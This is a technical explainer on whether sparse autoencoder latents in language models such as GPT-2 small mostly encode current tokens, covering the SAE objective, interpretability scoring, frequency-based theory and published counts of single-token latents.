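# Do sparse autoencoder latents just encode tokens and text statistics?

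## Sparse autoencoders, tokens and the question at issue

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts that a person can name. Each part is called a latent, and the latents and their directions together form a dictionary. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. Researchers use them because single neurons are poor units of explanation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The latents extracted from the same model looked far more specific, with one firing on Arabic script and another on DNA sequences.

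Many latents have a simpler trigger. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) examined the first 21 latents of a public dictionary for GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still a standard test subject. They found one for "told", one for "example" and one for "recipe" and "recipes". A sceptic can say that such a latent only registers which word the model is currently reading, and that a dictionary full of them describes English text and hardly describes the model. Judging that objection requires knowing how much of an activation represents the token to begin with, and what researchers mean when they call a latent interpretable.

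### What an activation holds

A language model reads tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Curved Inference* (2025) sets out the first steps: a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, each token has an ID number, and the model uses that number to look up a row of a learned table, the embedding matrix $E$. The row is a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. It becomes the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps for each position in the text. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it, a picture that *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) credits to Elhage and colleagues. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), layer $\ell$ performs the update

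$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward network works on each position separately. $h_\ell$ is the sum of the token's embedding, everything the layers have added so far and, in models such as GPT-2, a vector for the position. The embedding is still a term in this sum at the last layer.

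This makes it likely that the token's identity survives, but doesn't guarantee it, because a layer could in principle write the negative of the embedding and cancel it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger result. It proves that, under certain conditions, transformer language models map different input texts to different internal representations. It also reports no collisions in billions of tests on six models, and presents an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from the activations. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), GPT-2 meets all the conditions of the proof.

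However, even if the current token can be recovered from the residual vector in principle, an SAE may not pick it up. A map can give every text a distinct vector and still encode the current token only in tiny differences, while an SAE is trained to reduce squared error and so captures whatever is large in the vector. Dooms and Wilhelm came closer to measuring how large the token's contribution is. They took the residual vector at the last position of 38,000 prompts and compared it with the vectors that the same layer produces when the model reads a single token after the marker that opens a sequence. In every model and layer they tested, the nearest single-token vector belonged to the prompt's own last token, or to a near-identical spelling of it, for more than 20% of prompts. One of the models, Gemma 2B, has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so such matches would almost never happen by chance.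 Dooms and Wilhelm also found that in GPT-2 small, the last three tokens alone generally give an adequate approximation to the full vector at every depth. Context clearly affects the vector too, since for many prompts the nearest single-token vector belongs to a different token. But a method that looks for large, recurring structure in late layers will find token identity there.

### The autoencoder and its quality measures

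An SAE has one hidden layer, with many more units than the activation vector has dimensions. For an activation $x$, the encoder computes how strongly each latent fires, and the decoder adds up the latents' directions in those proportions:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Column $i$ of $W_d$ is the direction of latent $i$, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets. Training minimises

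$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' activations, and it pushes most activations to zero. The columns of $W_d$ have fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate. A common alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest encoder outputs at each position, setting the rest to zero. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mostly used $k = 32$, with 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions.

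The SAE is trained on a set of vectors and learns to describe each one with only a few latents. Neither version refers to meaning or to the model's later layers.

Researchers then check three numbers. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures: one minus the squared error, divided by the squared distance of the activations from their mean. The number of active latents per token, written L0, measures sparsity. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs with values from about 50 to about 820. The third number, loss recovered, tests the reconstruction inside the model. One replaces the activations with $\hat{x}$, lets the model carry on, and compares its prediction loss with the loss of the intact model and with the loss after replacing the activations with zeros:

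$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% with their main dictionary of 4,096 latents and 94.5% with their largest, of 131,072. They advised treating both figures with considerable caution, because recovering the last few per cent may take many more latents. Dooms and Wilhelm report a related figure, the added cross-entropy, which is the rise in loss divided by the intact model's loss. With either measure, the test requires a model that predicts well. Heap and colleagues point out that it makes no sense for a network with random weights, whose loss is very poor with or without the SAE.

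A dictionary can do well on all three numbers and reveal nothing. In a model that adds no position vector, a dictionary for the residual stream just after the embedding lookup could be a copy of the embedding table. It would have one latent per vocabulary item, with the item's embedding as its direction. If the encoder always picked the right latent, explained variance would be perfect, one latent would be active per token, and the model would recover all of its loss.

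### How a latent gets its interpretability score

Dictionaries hold thousands or millions of latents, too many to inspect by hand, so researchers use language models to describe and grade them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the open pipeline that much later work uses. The pipeline first runs the model and its SAE over a large body of text, 10 million tokens in this paper, and records where each latent fires. An explainer model then receives 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which the latent fired, with the firing tokens and their activation strengths marked, and writes a short description. Many earlier pipelines showed the explainer only the strongest examples. Paulo and colleagues found that this produces specific descriptions that don't fit weaker activations, and they recommend sampling more widely.

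A scorer model, finally, gets the description and fresh snippets, and has to work out from the description where the latent fires. The task takes several forms:

- In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced for neurons in 2023, the scorer predicts the strength of the latent at every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.
- In detection, the scorer reads a whole snippet and decides whether the latent fires anywhere in it.
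- In fuzzing, the snippet comes with some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether the marks are where the latent fires.

A common summary of performance on the two yes-or-no tasks is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

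An idealised version of the recipe latent would fire only on the token " recipe" (tokenizers often attach the preceding space to a word). All 40 snippets would then show the same marked word, and any competent explainer would write something like "the word 'recipe'". In detection, the scorer checks whether the snippet contains that word. Random negative snippets almost never do, so the AUROC is close to 1. Fuzzing is just as easy, because the scorer only checks whether the marks are on "recipe". Simulation is slightly harder, because the description doesn't specify how strongly the latent fires each time. But if the word occurs once per snippet and the standard deviation of the latent's strength is a quarter of its mean, a scorer that predicts one fixed value at "recipe" and zero elsewhere reaches a correlation of about 0.97. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the correlation is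 still about 0.89.

The scorer has done a string search. For a latent that responds to sarcasm, or to claims the writer believes to be false, the scorer would have to use judgement on every snippet, and the latent would probably score lower even if its description were exactly right. This scoring method therefore favours latents whose triggers are easy to describe, and single words are the easiest to describe.

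Paulo and colleagues noticed part of this problem. A description that names the right token but omits the context can still score high on fuzzing while doing worse on detection, especially for common tokens. For example, one of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in its own kind of text, such as mathematics. If the explainer writes only "the word *the*" for one of them, the scorer in a detection task finds "the" in nearly every snippet and cannot tell which ones activate the latent. A gap between the two scores is therefore a sign that the description missed context that matters. A description that names only " recipe" passes both tests because the token is rare, so no gap appears to signal missing context.

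The scores are also noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored latents from two models while changing the text corpus, the random sample of examples, the explainer and the wording of the descriptions. Together, these choices changed the scores more than the type of SAE did. When only the wording changed, stable differences between latents accounted for about a quarter of the variance in fuzzing scores, compared with more than four fifths for detection. Averages were much more stable, and mean detection on one model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. A dictionary's average score is therefore usable, but a single latent's fuzzing score is weak evidence.

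### Three claims inside "it's just tokens"

Someone who dismisses the recipe latent could mean one of three things. They could mean that the latent is an artifact of the dictionary, produced by SAE training, and that nothing distinct in the activations corresponds to it. They could mean that the direction exists only because the word is in the input. On this view, an untrained network would show it too, so the latent is not evidence of what the model has learned. Or they could accept that later layers use this direction, and mean only that the variable is simple.

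These claims are easy to confuse. Dooms and Wilhelm attribute token latents both to uneven word frequencies in SAE training data, an explanation about the dictionary, and to the dominance of recent tokens in the activations, an explanation about the input. Both may be true, but testing them takes different experiments.

| Claim about the latent | Retrain the SAE with another seed, size or text sample | Train an SAE on a network with random weights | Delete the latent while the model runs |
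|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact of the dictionary | It vanishes or changes its trigger | No prediction | No more effect than deleting a random direction of the same size |
| Reflection of the input | It comes back | A similar latent appears | No prediction |
| Variable the model uses | It comes back | No prediction | A specific effect that fits the token |

Retraining an SAE with a new random seed is a weak test, because if word frequencies in the training text produce a latent, the new seed will reproduce it. The experimenter has to change the text as well. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, used a better design to study latents that fire unusually often, which many had dismissed as training noise. They removed the subspace spanned by these latents from the activations and trained new SAEs on what was left. If the training procedure had produced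 the latents, similar ones should have formed again. Removing the subspace suppressed them, so they came from the residual stream. For token latents, the nearest equivalent is to supply each token's vector separately, through a lookup table, and see which latents the SAE still forms.

Testing the claim about input requires a comparison with an untrained network. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that injectivity holds at initialisation and that training preserves it, which gives a reason to expect token latents in the untrained network too. Being able to read the token off an activation is therefore no evidence of learning. Heap and colleagues ran the full comparison and, in many settings, got similar average interpretability scores from trained and random networks. But even if a random network had a latent that perfectly matched the recipe latent, the trained model may still have placed " recipe"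 close to " cook" and " ingredients". A test that only measures where the latent fires would not detect that difference.

Whether the model uses a latent depends on what later layers do with it. Bricken and colleagues argue that SAE training uses no information about what the rest of the network does with an activation, so if deleting a latent changes the output in a way that fits the latent's trigger, the fit must come from the model. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, report such effects for single-token latents in most of the layers they tested. Interpretability scores can't replace these experiments. Among the 90 SAEs that Wang and colleagues compared, those with higher scores were only slightly better for steering a model's output (a rank correlation of about 0.30).

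The second and third claims can both be true of the same latent. After the word " recipe", the next word is likely to be " for", but a model can predict this only if the identity of the current word reaches the layers that make the prediction. An untrained network also carries this information forward, but it doesn't use it to predict the next word well.

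## Theory: why sparse training favours frequent tokens

An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and training puts them wherever they reduce the loss most. Two theoretical arguments predict that many of them will encode tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm, in work first presented at a workshop in 2024, argue that short sequences recur so often in the training text that reconstructing them well reduces the loss more than learning rarer patterns. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that the sparsity penalty is larger for variation spread over many dimensions than for a single recurring cue.

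### The imbalance in the training data

A language model reads from left to right, so the activation vector at any position depends only on the tokens up to that point. The first vector in a text depends on one token, the second on a pair, and so on. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, but some are much more common in real text than others. Dooms and Wilhelm counted n-grams in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and found about 2,000 that could appear in an SAE's training data more than a million times as often as an arbitrary n-gram.

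Squared error adds up over training vectors, so a vector that recurs a million times has a million times the weight of one that appears once. Dooms and Wilhelm compare this to imbalanced regression, where a model trained mostly on common cases fits them closely and underestimates rare ones.

Taken literally, this argument covers very little of the data. Dooms and Wilhelm trained their own SAEs on contexts of 256 tokens, and only one token in each context has nothing before it except the opening marker. By the tenth position, most of the token sequences are unique. The argument therefore needs a second premise, that a token's vector late in a text still resembles the vector that token would produce alone. If it does, every occurrence of " the" is nearly a repeat of the same training example, whatever its position.

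### What a latent is worth

If a direction is present at a fraction $p$ of positions, with squared length $s^2$ each time, a latent that reconstructs it reduces the SAE's average error by roughly $p\,s^2$. If a token fills 1% of positions, a context pattern occurs at 0.001%, and their directions are equally long, the token latent reduces the error 1,000 times as much. The context pattern's direction would have to be about 32 times as long for its latent to reduce the error equally. An L1 penalty doesn't change the ratio, because at equal length both latents incur the same penalty each time they fire.

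Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn this reasoning into a formal model. They treat an activation as a sum of components, each present in only a small share of the data, and write the expected loss as

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here $p_i$ is the frequency of component $i$, $n_i$ is the number of latents the SAE allocates to it, $L_i(n_i)$ is the remaining loss on it, and $N$ is the size of the dictionary. If each component is either absent or present at a fixed strength, one latent is enough to represent it. The best solution then allocates one latent to each of the $N$ most frequent components. Michaud and colleagues note that this agrees with an earlier finding from Anthropic that SAEs learn concepts roughly in order of frequency.

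The model ranks components by frequency, whether or not they are tokens. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. If a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens followed the law exactly, only eight tokens would reach 1% of positions, and about 8,800 would exceed 0.001%. The rare context pattern would come after all 8,800. But a pattern present at 0.1% of positions would come after fewer than 90, and properties such as "this text is source code" can be far more common than that. Frequency alone therefore puts tokens ahead of rare context patterns only. Explaining why tokens would also come before common patterns requires the token's share of the vector to be large.

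Related tokens can also share a latent. Dooms and Wilhelm report that in GPT-2 the vectors of closely related tokens such as "cat" and "Cat" usually have a cosine similarity between 0.5 and 0.8 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular). At a cosine of 0.6, a single latent pointing midway between two equally long vectors captures 80% of the squared length of each. If both tokens have frequency $p$, the shared latent reduces the average squared error by $1.6p$, in units of one vector's squared length, and splitting it in two reduces the error by only another $0.4p$. A small dictionary therefore does better to keep the pair together and use the next latent elsewhere. This is consistent with the latent for "recipe" and "recipes", and it is a reason to expect rare tokens to share latents in groups.

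The opposite can happen to a common component that varies in more than one dimension. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling as dozens of latents divided the circle into ever shorter arcs. In their model, component $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on it shrinks as $n_i^{-\beta}$, where $n_i$ is the number of latents assigned to it. When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, common components take up a growing share of the dictionary. In one simulation with a single component of this kind, 100 million latents covered only 3 million components.

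If the token " the" has a slightly different vector in each kind of text, the same mechanism could explain why one dictionary has over a hundred latents for it. But Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. When their toy vectors varied in length as well as direction, adding latents soon stopped reducing the loss.

### How close activations stay to the last token

Dooms and Wilhelm support the second premise by comparing full activations with single-token vectors, which they call unigram residuals. They found that the last token's residual was the nearest to the full activation for more than 20% of prompts. They also measured, at each layer, the average cosine similarity between the full activation and three unigram residuals: the nearest in the whole vocabulary, the last token's, and, as a control, the first token's. The similarity to the nearest was very high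 in every model and layer, and the similarity to the last token's was often almost as high.

In a discussion of the work, Dooms and Wilhelm gave higher figures for GPT-2 small, where the nearest unigram residual was that of the exact last token for 77% of prompts at layer 5 and 35% at layer 10. Using more of the prompt's final tokens gives a closer match, and three are generally enough.

However, a high cosine may only reflect a large constant part shared by all activations at a layer. If that part makes up 90% of the squared length and the rest is unrelated, the cosine between any two activations is 0.9. An SAE's decoder offset $b_d$ can absorb the constant without using any latents. The nearest-vector test is more convincing because a shared part raises the similarity to every candidate, so it can't explain why the right token is the closest match. But that test only shows that token identity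 stands out. The value of a token latent depends on how much of the variation around the constant the token accounts for.

The resemblance also holds only for squared error. Dooms and Wilhelm state that replacing an activation with its n-gram approximation does not preserve the model's prediction loss. The part of the activation that the last few tokens don't explain is small in length but matters for predicting the next word. Representing that part reduces squared error only slightly, so an SAE trained on squared error is unlikely to represent it unless it has spare latents.

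### Whether dictionaries follow frequency

If the imbalance shapes the dictionary, an SAE should reconstruct common tokens better than rare ones. Dooms and Wilhelm fed single tokens to GPT-2 small and found that the reconstruction error of the public dictionaries at layers 5, 8 and 11 falls as a token's frequency in OpenWebText rises. Common inputs also activate fewer latents. The trend is weaker for pairs of tokens, probably because the most common pairs consist of common tokens that the SAE already reconstructs well. These results match the prediction, but they are correlations. Rare tokens might have vectors that are longer or harder to reconstruct for some other reason. Retraining the SAE on text with altered word frequencies could rule that out.

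Cho and colleagues tested whether tokens get latents of their own in proportion to their frequency, and a statistical test rejected that hypothesis. They found that 66.5% of single-token latents belong to tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 in frequency, two and a half times the baseline of 26.7%. Content nouns make up 52% of these latents, and function words such as "the" and "of" make up only 4.6%.

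This refutes a crude version of the imbalance argument, in which tokens get latents in proportion to their frequency. The allocation model instead predicts a cutoff, with one latent for each token that is frequent enough. If a dictionary had exactly one latent for each of the 10,000 most common tokens, 90% of its latents would be for tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000. Cho and colleagues' result is closer to this pattern than to proportional allocation, but it doesn't confirm the cutoff, because their strict definition excludes latents that several unrelated tokens share.

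### What the sparsity penalty does to spread-out variation

Ma and colleagues were studying latents that other researchers had linked to reasoning, and wanted to know why such latents might respond to words like "wait". Their theorem concerns an activation with a fixed part and a variable part:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The vector $v_1$ stands for a cue that always appears in the same form, with strength $a \ge 0$. The random vector $g$ lies in the span of the other $k-1$ directions and stands for everything that differs between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and the order of steps. Its coordinates along those directions are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance $1/(k-1)$. The energy of $g$, meaning its squared length, therefore has expected value 1 for any $k$, and the variable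 part of $h$ has expected energy $b^2$.

The theorem supplies the decoder with a perfect dictionary, a matrix $W$ whose columns are $v_1, \dots, v_k$. The code $z^*$ is the list of activations that minimises $\|h - Wz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, with $\lambda$ the strength of the L1 penalty. Theorem 3.1 limits how much energy the code keeps from the variable part, which occupies entries 2 to $k$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|z^*_{2:k}\|_2^2\big] \;\le\; b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

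where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution.

The proof uses the fact that the columns of $W$ are perpendicular, so the minimisation splits into a separate problem for each coordinate. The solution sets a coordinate to zero if its size is at most the threshold $\lambda/2$, and otherwise shrinks it by $\lambda/2$. The cue is a single coordinate of size $a$, so it shrinks to $a - \lambda/2$ whenever $a$ exceeds the threshold. The variable part splits its energy among $k-1$ coordinates, each with a standard deviation of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. As $k$ grows, these coordinates shrink but the threshold stays the same. The number $u$ is the threshold divided by this standard deviation.

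A penalty of $\lambda = 0.4b$ puts the threshold at $0.2b$. With 100 variable dimensions, each coordinate has a standard deviation of $0.1b$, so $u = 2$ and the bound is about 5% of the energy. With 400 dimensions, $u = 4$ and the bound is below 0.01%. The exact expression in the proof, $2\big[(1+u^2)(1-\Phi(u)) - u\,\phi(u)\big]$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, gives even smaller shares. A cue with the same energy as the whole variable part, $a = b$, keeps $0.8^2$, or 64%, of its energy in every case.

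| Variable dimensions ($k-1$) | $u$ | Bound on share kept | Exact share kept | Share of cue kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | no constraint (above 100%) | 32% | 64% |
| 100 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% | 64% |
| 400 | 4 | 0.0067% | 0.0006% | 64% |

These figures depend heavily on the penalty. At $\lambda = 0.1b$, the code keeps 42% of the energy from 100 dimensions.

Many current SAEs use TopK instead of an L1 penalty, and the corresponding result for TopK is much weaker. Ma and colleagues show that if the variable part fills $k-1$ dimensions, a code with $K$ active latents keeps at most a share $\frac{K}{k-1}\big(2\log(2(k-1)) + 2\big)$ of its energy. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so the variable part can fill at most 767. With 32 active latents, a common setting, the bound allows up to 70%. A direct calculation for normal variables gives about a quarter. A TopK code would therefore still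 favour the cue, but it would not eliminate the rest.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, and say that it describes idealised decoding, not the training of an SAE. The dictionary is given in advance, so the theorem can't predict which latents training would create. The dictionary also has at most as many columns as the activation has dimensions, whereas real dictionaries often have many times more. An SAE could use the extra latents to represent common combinations of the variable directions, with one latent for each. The theorem rules this out by assuming that $g$ is normally distributed and spread evenly in all directions, so that no combination is more common than another. But if people check their work in ten typical ways, each with its own vector, the variation consists of ten recurring patterns that an SAE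 could learn one by one.

The assumption that $g$ has mean zero matters even more. It implies that different pieces of reasoning have nothing in common except the cue. If the model instead added the same vector whenever it was partway through a derivation, whatever the wording, that vector would be a stable one-dimensional component, and the penalty would not suppress it, as it does not suppress the word "wait". The theorem shows that sparse codes favour whatever is constant, but it doesn't require $v_1$ to represent a token. Whether a model represents reasoning, or any other context, by a constant direction is an empirical question.

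Sparsity can also favour specific latents through feature absorption, which Ma and colleagues distinguish from their own result. For example, a latent for the word "short" also encodes that the word starts with s. The broader "starts with s" latent then fails to fire on "short", because the sparsity penalty is lower when one latent fires than when two do. This effect requires only a narrow property nested inside a broad one, not high-dimensional variation.

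*Priors in time* offers a further explanation, separate from frequency and dimension. It argues that standard SAEs treat each activation in isolation and so implicitly assume that concepts occur independently from one position to the next. But a text that is about law at one word is usually still about law at the next, while the current token changes at nearly every step. Standard SAE training doesn't use this difference, because it shuffles the positions and computes the loss on each one separately. If this is the main problem, changing the objective should produce more context-dependent latents even when the text and its word frequencies stay the same.

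### Why a cheap latent may still be informative

The imbalance argument predicts which latents an SAE has room for, but not what those latents encode. A unigram residual at layer 8 is the output of eight layers that have processed the token. In a trained model, it can include information those layers have learned to add to the token's embedding, such as the word's part of speech or its likely continuations. Word frequency would favour a latent for such a learned direction just as much as one for the raw embedding.

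A token's frequency can also lead sparse training to learn latents that depend on context. A latent that fires on " the" only in mathematical writing is learned partly because " the" is common, but it fires only if the activation also carries information about the surrounding text. Counting the latents that respond to particular tokens would not distinguish it from a latent that fires on every " the".

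## Counting token latents in public dictionaries

Estimates of the share of latents that are token latents range from more than two thirds to almost none, and researchers reached both extremes on the same public SAEs. The estimates differ mostly because researchers defined and measured token dependence differently.

### Measures of token dependence

The most direct test is to give the model a single token and record which latents fire. Dooms and Wilhelm did this for every token in GPT-2's vocabulary, with only the opening marker in front, and counted a latent as strongly activated if its value exceeded 5. They also tested how much context it takes to activate a latent. They took the text on which the latent fires most strongly and fed the model only the last token, then the last two, and so on, until the latent reached 90% of its original strength.

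Cho and colleagues instead work from stored records of what activates each latent. They take the 20 entries with the highest activations and compute two numbers. The gap ratio compares the highest activation $v_1$ with the second highest $v_2$:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

Lexical purity is the share of the 20 slots that the most frequent word fills, ignoring capital letters and leading spaces. In practice, Cho and colleagues also group forms with the same stem, such as "triangle" and "triangles". Their "complete word" condition requires the top token to carry the mark that begins a new word, which excludes fragments such as "ing".

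Heap and colleagues use token distribution entropy. They add up a latent's activation on each token across its strongest examples and divide by the total, so that each token $t$ has a share $p_t$. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

It is zero if all the activation falls on one token, and it rises as the activation spreads over more tokens.

Suppose a latent for " recipe" has 10 and 6 as its two highest activations. Its gap ratio is (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4. If forms of "recipe" fill 14 of its top 20 slots, its purity is 0.7. If 90% of its activation falls on " recipe", 5% on " cook" and 5% on " dish", its entropy is 0.57 bits. A latent that spread its activation equally over 20 tokens would have an entropy of 4.3 bits.

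Now suppose the latent responds just as strongly to " recipes", so that its two highest activations are both 10 and each form has 45% of the total. Its purity is still 0.7, because purity groups the two forms. Its entropy rises to 1.47 bits and its gap ratio falls to zero, although most people would still call it a token latent.

Ma and colleagues use a looser measure, the share of a latent's activation that falls on the 30 tokens where its average activation is highest. In their experiments, between 30% and 78% of latents had more than half of their activation on those 30 tokens. They had selected these latents for their link to reasoning text, so the range doesn't describe a whole dictionary. Ranking tokens by average activation can also mislead. If a latent fires moderately on thousands of occurrences of " the" and strongly on 30 rare words, the list contains only the rare words, even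 though " the" accounts for most of the activation.

Gap ratio, purity, entropy and concentration all describe the moments when a latent fires, so they don't measure how often it fires on a given token. A latent can fire only on " recipe" and still be inactive on most occurrences of that token. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a latent that fires only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Two other latents in the same dictionary also fire on apostrophes, one in words like "I'll" and "they'll" and the other in words like "don't" and "won't". If each fires only on the apostrophe token, each has an entropy of zero and a purity of 1, even though telling them apart requires information about the surrounding text.

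The bare-token test doesn't solve this problem. If a latent fires on an apostrophe at the start of a text, the token is enough to activate it there, but the latent may not fire on most apostrophes in ordinary sentences.

### Early counts for GPT-2 small

Dooms and Wilhelm studied RES-JB, a set of SAEs that Joseph Bloom trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small and released in 2024. It has a dictionary of 24,576 latents for each of the model's 12 layers. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents reconstruct common unigrams and that almost 70% reconstruct common bigrams. The two groups overlap, since a common pair usually ends in a common token. Dooms and Wilhelm don't state the rule behind these estimates, but they do report that 76% of the latents in layer 8 activate on at least one bare token.

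That criterion is easy to meet by chance, because GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and each latent can fire on any of them. If each latent had a one in 50,257 chance of firing on each token at random, 63% of latents would fire at least once.

A better test is whether a latent's response to bare tokens predicts what activates it in longer text. Dooms and Wilhelm report that, among the 76% of latents that fire on some bare token, the strongest bare token matched what activates the latent in longer text for 39%, and at least one activating bare token did for 66%. These are about 30% and 50% of the whole dictionary. Another 26% of the dictionary fires on some bare token but responds to different tokens in longer text, and the remaining 24% fires on no bare token.

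Half of the layer-8 latents match at least one token, which is the best available estimate of how many have a trigger you can read off a list of tokens. But as with the apostrophes, a match doesn't show that the latent fires at every occurrence of the token. The test also always places the token directly after the opening marker, and Dooms and Wilhelm warn that this position may make some latents fire, or prevent them from firing, whatever the token is.

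The 21 latents that Dooms and Wilhelm examined by hand, including the one for "recipe", come from this layer-8 dictionary. They divide as follows:

- Nine respond to a single token, such as "Pier", "With" or "in".
- Four respond to a set of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years".
- Three respond to a set of token pairs, such as the "s" after a number in "20s".
- Four depend at least partly on more distant context, according to the labels. One of these combines a set of adjectives about fame with context, and another combines phrases such as "due to" with context.
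- Dooms and Wilhelm could not label the remaining one.

Single tokens and sets of tokens make up 13 of the 21 latents, or 62%. With so few, the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, even if the first 21 are a fair sample. The labels are also a matter of judgement. The table lists a latent for "solved", "addressed" and "resolved" as a collection of unigrams, but someone else might say it represents the idea of dealing with a problem.

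### A strict count across six models

Cho and colleagues (July 2026) examined 3.9 million latents in six models, including all 12 RES-JB dictionaries. They looked for single-token latents, which respond to one word and its variants. The number they found in GPT-2 small depends heavily on the thresholds:

| Minimum gap ratio | Minimum purity | Complete word required | Latents found | Divided by one layer (24,576) | Divided by all 12 layers (294,912) |
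|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% |

Cho and colleagues report the percentages in the fifth column and use 1.48% as their main figure. They calculate it by adding up the latents found in all 12 layers and dividing by the size of one layer's dictionary. They state this rule, but elsewhere they wrongly describe the figure as the fraction of a layer's latents. Across all 12 dictionaries, 0.12% of latents meet the main definition.

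The complete-word condition causes the largest drop in the table, removing 91% of the latents that had passed the other two tests. It makes sense for finding whole-word latents, but it also excludes latents that fire only on a word fragment, which depend just as much on the current token.

The count also depends on which stored records one uses. When Cho and colleagues exported the activation records again, they found 219 latents using the top 5 entries, 171 using the top 7 and 164 using the top 10. The figure of 364 comes from the original export, which used 20 entries. They say the two exports are not on a common scale, so the number of entries alone can't explain the difference.

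Still, the latents that pass do seem to represent words. The automatically written description contains the top token for 64% of them, compared with 8% of the other latents. Their decoder directions are also closer to the embedding of their top token, with an average cosine similarity of 0.67, compared with 0.39 for the others. However, the definition leaves out many token latents.

Layer 0 contains 331 (91%) of the 364 latents, while layer 1 has 17 and layer 8 has one. The RES-JB dictionaries take as input the residual stream as it enters each layer, which at layer 0 is just the token's embedding plus the vector for its position. Every latent at this layer therefore depends only on the token and its position, yet just 1.35% of them meet the strict definition. The others may respond to several tokens, to two forms of a word equally, to fragments or to positions. So a low count under this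 definition is not evidence that the remaining latents depend on context.

The concentration in layer 0 fits with other evidence that token dependence weakens with depth. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia research models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the trained models, token distribution entropy rose from layer to layer. Dooms and Wilhelm also found that latents at layer 5 of GPT-2 began to fire on shorter pieces of text than latents at layer 10 did.

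### Larger models and other families of SAEs

Under the strict definition, prevalence falls from 1.48% in GPT-2 small to 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B, two Google models with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. By Cho and colleagues' counting rule, the two Gemma percentages correspond to about 77 of 425,984 latents and about 23 of 688,128. They also report a steeper decline for layer 0 alone, from 1.35% in GPT-2 small to 0.50% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.01% in Gemma-2-9B. But 0.50% of Gemma-2-2B's layer-0 dictionary is 82 latents, more than the 77 that the rule gives for all its layers, so the two series can't come from the same count.

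The widest contrast is between GemmaScope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for the Gemma models, and LlamaScope, a collection for Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model about the size of Gemma-2-9B. Cho and colleagues report that single-token latents are 46 times as prevalent in GemmaScope. Dividing GemmaScope's 0.14% by 46 gives one latent in a LlamaScope dictionary of 32,768, so the ratio compares about 23 latents with one. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, which covers 3.5 million latents in five models, gives the same 46-fold figure, but only for layer 0.

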